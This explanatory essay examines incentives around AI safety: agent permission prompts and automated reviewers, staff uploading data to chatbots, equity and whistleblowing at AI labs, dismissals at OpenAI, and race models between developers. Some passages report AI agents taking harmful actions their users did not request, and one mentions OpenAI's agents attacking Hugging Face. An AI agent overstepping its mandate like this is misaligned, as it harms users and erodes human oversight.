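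There is some evidence that people pay more attention to important requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user can reject a plan because she wants a different design, so the 39% partly reflects users' design preferences.

Users could also write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of work by an AI agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the rules blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or using an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

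The program could also learn from the user's past decisions and stop asking about actions she usually allows. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely they look depends on time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Otherwise, a tired user who clicks "approve" fifty times would teach the program that she approves of those actions, much as a hurried rater can teach a reward model to score flattery highly.

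Anthropic took most of these decisions away from users in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer checks each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

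A default matters because people who never open the settings keep it. Under the old default, many users had opened the settings, and some had removed the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For those users, even an imperfect automated reviewer is an improvement, since the alternative was often no review. Simon Willison, who writes about AI on his weblog, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

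Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so careful users may have used manual approval for the most dangerous work. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because its AI agents are more useful when they can run for hours. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

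Even a good reviewer will miss something, so it helps if users can undo the damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes checkpoints that let developers reverse both code changes and other actions, and separate rules for low-risk, risky and forbidden actions. It presents these as ideas for future studies to test. Checkpoints would reduce the harm from a careless approval, but they can't recall a confidential file the program has already sent to a stranger.

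### Company data in public chatbots

An employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot may save an hour, but the customers bear most of the risk. They haven't agreed to it and usually won't find out, so the employee can't justify it by arguing that adults may take their own risks.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), 48% of employees who used AI at work said they had put company information into public AI tools, if only rarely. About half had also uploaded copyrighted material. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have been reluctant to admit doing these things.

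Ignorance explains part of this. Among employees who used AI, 56% had done so at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 19% didn't know if their organisation had a policy on generative AI. A clear rule would help them. But uploading sensitive or copyrighted material was most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI:

| Employee's account of the organisation's policy | Share who had uploaded such material |
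|---|---|
| Bans generative AI | 67% |
| Guides its use | 56% |
| Not sure if there is a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The first group knowingly broke the ban, so a longer manual would probably not have stopped them. But only 6% of employees reported a ban, and the figures don't show that bans cause uploads. An employer may ban AI because employees have already uploaded confidential files, and firms with more sensitive data have more reason both to write a policy and to worry about what staff upload.

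The survey gives some idea of what people gain. Almost half worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and respondents under more strain at work tended to use it less carefully. More than half had concealed their use or presented AI-generated work as their own. Concealment suggests they expected someone to object, although some may have hidden permitted use because they wanted the credit.

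An approved tool reduces what an employee gains by using a forbidden one. Suppose a forbidden chatbot saves him $40 worth of time on a report, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that his employer will notice. Without an approved alternative, he will obey the rule only if he expects a penalty worth more than $800 to him. If an approved tool saves him $35, the forbidden one is worth only $5 more, and a penalty worth more than $100 is enough. But this effect disappears if the approved tool is slow, refuses ordinary requests or takes three weeks to get.

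Employers had often left staff to find their own tools. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. The survey didn't test whether a convenient approved tool reduces forbidden uploads. A large company could test this by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its departments first and comparing how much confidential material each half sent to public chatbots.

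## What do developers' employees stand to lose by upholding the goal?

An engineer at an AI developer who reports a safety problem may risk shares worth millions of dollars, a promotion and her place on work that only a few companies can offer. That is far more than the hour an office worker might save by breaking a ban on public chatbots. The financial stakes are now fairly clear at one company, Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, but it is much harder to tell how often they change what employees do.

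### How an unvested grant raises the price of objecting

AI developers pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. These usually vest in stages, meaning that an employee gets to keep each part only after she has worked there long enough. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally loses any part that hasn't vested.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of some $44 million each, according to a CNBC calculation in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely, and outsiders can only estimate the spread. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that 2,800 current and former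 employees could hold that much in vested shares alone. The company's own filing is firmer evidence. It shows that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, about $73 billion of which had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Most of the other $46 billion presumably depended on people keeping their jobs.

Invented numbers show how such a grant affects someone with a doubt. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $960,000, which vests at $20,000 a month over four years. Nothing vests until she has worked for six months, when she receives the first $120,000 at once. A rival would hire her at any time on the same terms. She would give up $50,000 to have her doubt heard. As with the tester who feared a bad review, silence pays when the risk of dismissal exceeds the value of speaking divided by the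 cost:

| When she considers objecting | Equity she loses if dismissed | Silence pays when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4, share price unchanged | $80,000 | 63% |
| Just after month 6, share price unchanged | Nothing | Never |
| Month 24, share price up tenfold | $4.32 million | 1.2% |
| Month 48, everything vested | Nothing | Never |

In month 4 she has worked towards $80,000 that she hasn't received, and she would start from zero on the rival's grant. By month 24, the unvested half of her grant would be worth $480,000 at the original share price, and the rival would match that amount over the next two years. If the share price has risen tenfold, the unvested half is worth $4.8 million, but the rival still offers $480,000. Most of her financial reason to stay therefore comes from the rise in the share price. A tenfold rise is modest by Anthropic's standards, since the average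 option in its filing lets the holder buy a share for $2.91.

Resigning would cost the employee more than objecting because the loss is certain. In month 24 she would lose $4.32 million by resigning, while an objection with a 5% risk of dismissal would cost her $216,000 on average. Both are far more than the $50,000 she is willing to pay.

In month 4, she would lose less by waiting two months to speak. But a delay can make her objection useless. For example, OpenAI released and withdrew the flattering update of April 2025 within days.

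Vested shares create a different conflict, because the company normally can't take them away but a warning that delays a product may lower their price. Someone with $10 million in shares loses $100,000 if the price falls by 1%, and she can remove that interest only by selling. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million in shares from each person with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. After the 2026 listing, employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the annual results, but they had to wait longer to sell the rest.

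Even an employee who plans to give her money away has a stake. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic matches the vested shares that staff pledge to charity. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which Anthropic matches one for one. A charity could therefore receive $4 million from an early employee's pledge of $1 million, but it would get nothing if she resigned before those shares vested. She may find it harder to leave than a colleague who wanted the money for a house.

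Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. That fits the example, but people also stay in jobs they enjoy or believe in. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by checking whether resignations jump just after large vesting dates.

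### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Shares there start to vest after six months, so he received none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

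Coxon's choice shows that unvested shares don't keep everyone at a company. It is weaker evidence of what someone in her second year would do with a grant that has grown tenfold. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his choice isn't evidence that its employees break their safety rules. He feared that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later.

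He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a summary of his Wall Street Journal interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Better enforcement of the company's existing rules would not have kept him, because he disagreed with its overall course.

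Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. These people spoke under their own names while they had shares to lose, which counts against the idea that equity silences everyone. However, a general warning is fairly safe at a company that told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it probably takes more courage to tell a manager that this month's model must not ship.

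### Promotion, status and interesting work

Promotions can create a conflict even for an employee who owns no shares. A launch has a date and a list of contributors, but preventing a harm leaves an employee little to show a promotion committee. Suppose an engineer suspects a serious fault in a new model and asks for a month's delay to look for it, and that such suspicions prove right one time in ten. If the delay costs the company $10 million and a fault that reached the public would cost it $200 million, the company gains $10 million on average by letting her look.

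Her own calculation is different. If she finds a fault, her standing rises by $g$. If she finds nothing, colleagues remember the delay and her standing falls by $b$. Asking for the delay helps her career only if

$$0.1g > 0.9b$$

Suppose an employee asks for a search whenever she suspects a fault, and nine searches in ten find nothing. Asking helps her career only if the credit for finding a real fault is more than nine times as large as the blame for a false alarm. A company can therefore want her to ask and still have a promotion system in which asking hurts her chances. It could fix this by judging whether her suspicion was reasonable given the evidence she had, so that the nine fruitless searches would not count against her.

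Public evidence about AI companies concerns praise more than pay. In video interviews, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers said that laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. The AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research recorded the interviews and shared them with Reuters, whose report ran in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

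The interviewees are informed but not typical. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Safety staff are well placed to notice whom their employer praises, but most people think their own team deserves more credit. The companies could settle the question by comparing promotion rates for model builders and testers of similar seniority.

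Many researchers may value interesting work as much as rank. Only insiders can study a company's unreleased models, and they need its computing power to do so. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, he said his team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total computing power. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Reuters that before she left in 2024 the company was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to influence. An employee who expects to lose access to models or computing power by objecting may keep quiet so that she can continue her safety research.

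Friendships are the hardest stake to measure. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Because nearly everyone signed, those who didn't stood out. Transformer names four people with safety concerns who appear not to have signed, including Leike, although he also called on the board to resign. All four had left by the following May, and two of them resigned publicly over safety. But people may have signed out of loyalty to friends, concern for their shares or a sincere belief that the board was wrong, and we can't tell which from the letter alone.

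### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, that July.

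A Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how OpenAI investigated a suspected leak of details of its model designs. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denied passing confidential information to reporters, and the three OpenAI researchers denied sharing any outside the company.

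OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his safety warnings.

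Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that encourages staff to challenge AI companies, finds the stated reasons weak. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he points out that the three received different explanations at simultaneous meetings, so he thinks the reasons were probably a pretext. That is suspicious, but a company investigating a leak might also dismiss several people at once for different breaches. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

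The dismissals can discourage objections either way. If they raised the engineer's estimate of her risk from 1% to 2%, she would keep quiet in month 24. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, though the fear would be understandable. He wants OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may talk to outside auditors. Such rules could reassure people who want to raise a doubt without protecting anyone who leaks secrets.

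### Unauthorised changes at xAI

Employees sometimes break an internal rule without any visible personal gain. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it.

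In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process and violating its policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI did not show that either change brought anyone a reward. The February instruction protected the owner's reputation, so an employee might have added it to please him. But someone who sincerely thought those sources were unfair could have written the same line, as could someone making a clumsy repair to a biased answer. An investigator would need to know whether the employee would have made the change if Musk could never learn of it. For May there is even less to go on, because xAI gave neither a name nor a motive.

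A review that nobody can bypass would help in all of these cases, whatever the motive, unless a manager had wanted the change. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the changes went against its wishes.

### Whose goal does the employee break?

A company might announce the goal "do not flatter users" and then promote whoever does most to increase daily use. An engineer who makes the model more flattering would violate the stated goal but serve the operative one, meaning the goal the company rewards. Her employer would get the increase in use it wanted, but the people who relied on the announcement would not get the model they were promised. Closer supervision by her managers might only make her better at increasing daily use.

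The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this gap in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, and that following those rules strictly can get in the way of the work. Managers therefore keep the rules only loosely connected to daily work, avoid checking too closely whether the two match, and rely on everyone to assume that colleagues act in good faith. An AI company could likewise publish a safety framework to satisfy governments and customers without anyone intending to deceive them.

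Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, and a gap between rules and practice can have other causes. A company may sincerely want a model that never flatters but not know how to build one. Budgets and promotions are better evidence of the goal a company actually pursues than the finished product is, because managers control them directly. If Leike's account is accurate, the shortage of computing power at OpenAI is a good example of such evidence, since the company had promised a specific amount.

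Staff have made broader complaints too. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions, according to Scripps News. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising, warning that the company might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement. Neither statement, as Scripps News reports it, identifies a decision in which a manager rewarded a breach.

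In November 2026 employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the sources' colleagues doubted that the companies could safely release their newest models, and some employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and a fear about a future choice is weaker evidence than an account of a past one. But employees who own shares would profit from a release, so their warnings go against their financial interest.

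OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In September it had also said it was holding back a model more powerful than those it had released. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Costly decisions like these are better evidence of the goal a company actually pursues than its promises are, though a company may also delay a model to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit.

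Growth can change the operative goal without anyone deciding to change it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. Newer employees may have joined for the pay or the technology, and so may place less value on raising doubts. They also tend to have more of their shares still unvested. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision.

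### Employees who can afford to object

Leading researchers have far more freedom than the engineer in month 24. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies compete for them with favourable vesting schedules and packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain such people. These researchers have little to fear from dismissal and can put strong pressure on a company by threatening to leave. Wiblin also argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

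Researchers seem to have used this power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that promotes AI after some of them openly criticised it. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed that change to what the company was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives had also responded to a political backlash. All three could have contributed.

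Employees also risk less when they act as a group. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition to pace the development of advanced AI, and a company can't easily dismiss them all. But a tester who finds a fault can't wait for that many people to back her, and she may not have a lucrative offer from a rival company.

Others have given up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company afterwards. His case and Coxon's show that some people value speaking more than a large sum of money, but we can't tell from them how many others chose the money, because those people have no reason to announce it.

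### When building fast looks like the safe choice

Some employees see no conflict between their shares and safety. In a post that appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the dangers but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. An employee who believes this may argue against delaying a launch because she thinks the delay would let a rival get ahead and make the world less safe. She is then serving the safety goal as she understands it.

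The belief is also convenient for anyone who gains from a launch. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and now works for a nonprofit, says companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation and could stop on their own.

Pay probably doesn't explain the belief that AI is dangerous. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. In a much wider survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or permanent, severe harm to humanity's prospects was also 10%, although only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Pay could more plausibly affect whether employees go on to conclude that their own company should be the one to build it. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly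 reduced the risks.

Researchers could study whether owning shares affects employees' judgment by asking them the same questions before and after they sell. If employees became less confident after selling that their company should build the technology, the money had probably been influencing them. If their answers stayed the same, changing how the company pays them would be unlikely to change their minds.

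## How does competition between companies reach the individual employee?

An employee may oppose a delay because she thinks a rival would overtake her company. Whether she is right depends on what each company gains by hurrying and how its rivals respond. Competition can also affect her work when she isn't thinking about rivals, because it tightens her deadlines and gives her company more to lose from every delay.

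### Two kinds of race

Suppose companies A and B are each preparing a new model, and each can test it carefully or hurry. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, in invented numbers:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A does better by hurrying whether B is careful (4 instead of 3) or hurries too (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI industry.

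Now suppose a rushed model costs its maker so many customers that hurrying against a careful rival is worth only 2. This is an assurance game:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice is now to do the same as B. If A believes there is a probability $q$ that B will be careful, being careful is worth $3q$ to A on average and hurrying is worth $2q + (1-q)$, so A is careful when $q$ is above one half. Evidence about B's testing could raise A's estimate of $q$ from 40% to 70% and so lead A to be careful instead of hurrying.

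The same evidence would not change A's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where being careful is worth $3q$ and hurrying is worth $4q + (1-q)$. Hurrying is worth exactly 1 more, even if A is certain that B will be careful. A would choose to be careful only if it faced a penalty of more than 1 for hurrying, or a rival that would retaliate.

Retaliation can keep the companies careful if they compete again with every new model. If B stays careful until A hurries, and then hurries in every round after that, A gains 1 once by hurrying but loses 2 in each later round. Being careful then pays as long as A gives each round at least a third of the weight of the one before. But if A thinks this model could settle the race permanently, perhaps because the model could build its own successors, A has little reason to fear retaliation.

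### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a single race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

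A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care which team wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. It also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

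$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with $\mu = 1$, so that dropping every precaution can just make up for the largest possible gap in capability:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
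| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues warn that information can be dangerous, and these results, though not forecasts, show why. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by $e$. A leader with a close rival therefore cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to take even greater risks to win.

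Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

In this model, information about capability is dangerous. In an assurance game, however, an outside check that a rival is keeping its precautions helps. AI companies readily publish their benchmark scores, so they may be closer to the dangerous case than to the helpful one.

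Armstrong and colleagues list possible refinements to their race model, such as unequal enmity, uncertain information and a gradual race instead of an immediate equilibrium. Later work focuses more on how companies could change the rules they compete under. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call the race a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting. The paper also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause similar models until the danger has been dealt with. In the race model, such a rule would protect the leading company's position while it made repairs, removing its reason to cut safety when a rival was close.

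### From the rival's launch to the tester's desk

Competition between companies usually reaches a tester as a deadline. Suppose she has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault in any week of testing. Over four weeks she has a 76% chance of finding it, but if managers bring the launch forward and leave her one week, the chance falls to 30%, even if she follows every instruction and works just as hard.

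Competition also puts pressure on managers. A magazine feature saved on Readwise describes Anthropic days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Competitors were rushing out models, and chief executive Dario Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Acting on a safety concern then would have been expensive, whatever the company's policy. At OpenAI, competition from Google prompted Altman's "code red".

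Competition also changes what the tester gains by speaking and what she could lose. In the earlier example, she kept quiet if the risk of harm to her career was above 40%. Suppose she now thinks there is an even chance that a rival will release an equally flattering model to the same people, in which case her warning protects nobody. Speaking is then worth 1 to her instead of 2. If a delay also costs the company more, colleagues may blame her more, and the possible harm to her career may rise from 5 to 10. She would then keep quiet at any risk above 10%, although nobody has threatened her or changed the rule against flattery.

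### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Coxon attributed to his colleagues the argument that a careful company must build AI first because others would be less responsible. This argument assumes that a rival could do the same about as soon, and would be more dangerous if it did. It also assumes that the company's own haste prevents more danger than it adds and does not make the rival hurry too. Finally, it assumes that there is no better option, such as slowing down together.

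Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it leads at a careful pace and a 15% chance if it leads in a hurry, while a reckless rival has a 20% chance if it leads. If slowing down loses the lead with probability $q$, the total risk of slowing down is $10\% + 10\% \times q$. Hurrying is safer when $q$ is above 50%, assuming it keeps the company in front. But the rival may respond by speeding up. If the company then keeps its lead only 70% of the time and the rival's risk rises to 30%, the total risk of hurrying is 19.5%, so hurrying is safer only when $q$ is above 95%.

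The argument is therefore strongest when the race is close and the rival really is worse and is already going as fast as it can. Felstead reports Anthropic's version, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. American companies make the same point about China, where start-ups have produced competitive models.

This argument is much weaker as a reason to skip two weeks of testing. A company that is three months ahead won't lose its lead in that time, so $q$ is close to zero for that decision, even if it would be high for a decision to stop work altogether. Employees can easily apply a conclusion about the whole company to this month's launch, where it may be false.

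Felstead points out that each company may also believe it is more careful than its competitors. If three companies each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. An employee could test her belief by asking what her company does that its closest rival doesn't, and whether people outside both companies agree.

For a goal like "do not flatter users", the argument depends on how many users would leave. If a tenth moved to a rival's flattering chatbot, the company would still protect the other nine tenths by giving them candid answers.

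### What Anthropic changed, and what the industry asked for

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it is.

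The change is defensible if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst payoff and doesn't stop the others from racing. But it also weakens the position of employees who think the safeguards are inadequate. Under the old pledge, they could ask managers to keep a promise. Now they may also have to argue about the size of the company's lead, which executives are better placed to judge.

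In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. A company says this if it thinks it is in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, or if it wants others to think so. Anthropic gave up nothing by making this offer, since no system for verifying a pause existed.

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to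 build them. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasises that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies see a collective problem, but weaker evidence that staff are defying their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signatories could also keep working at full speed without contradicting the letter.

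On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, though not stop training them. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

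*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but they did not all endorse the same thing. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model would give testers more time before release, but the people who train models would still be racing. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

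Critics noted that Anthropic would benefit from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies much more than established ones. In the race model, however, protecting the leader's position also allows it to be more careful, so Anthropic's gain doesn't prove the proposal insincere or useless. A limit that disadvantaged Anthropic more than its rivals would be a better test of the company's sincerity.

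### Could rivals lawfully slow down together?

Even willing companies may fear agreeing to pause. Two people told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the companies feared a joint pause would cause antitrust trouble. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into that category. Safety may not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves.

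The law therefore causes the most difficulty for companies in a prisoner's dilemma. To escape the dilemma, they need commitments, monitoring and penalties for any company that hurries, but Felstead notes that these features also help to prove an illegal agreement. In an assurance game, each company could slow down independently and publish evidence of this, which is much safer legally. Altman seemed to favour this approach when he wrote that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

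The fear of being sued was reasonable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for chatbots brought a proposed class action against the four companies on 18 September. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down. The plaintiffs cited the July letter as an earlier step. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

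AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials were sceptical, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, a former Justice Department antitrust chief, argues that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. His view is most convincing for sharing technical information about threats, which government guidance has addressed since 2014. That guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

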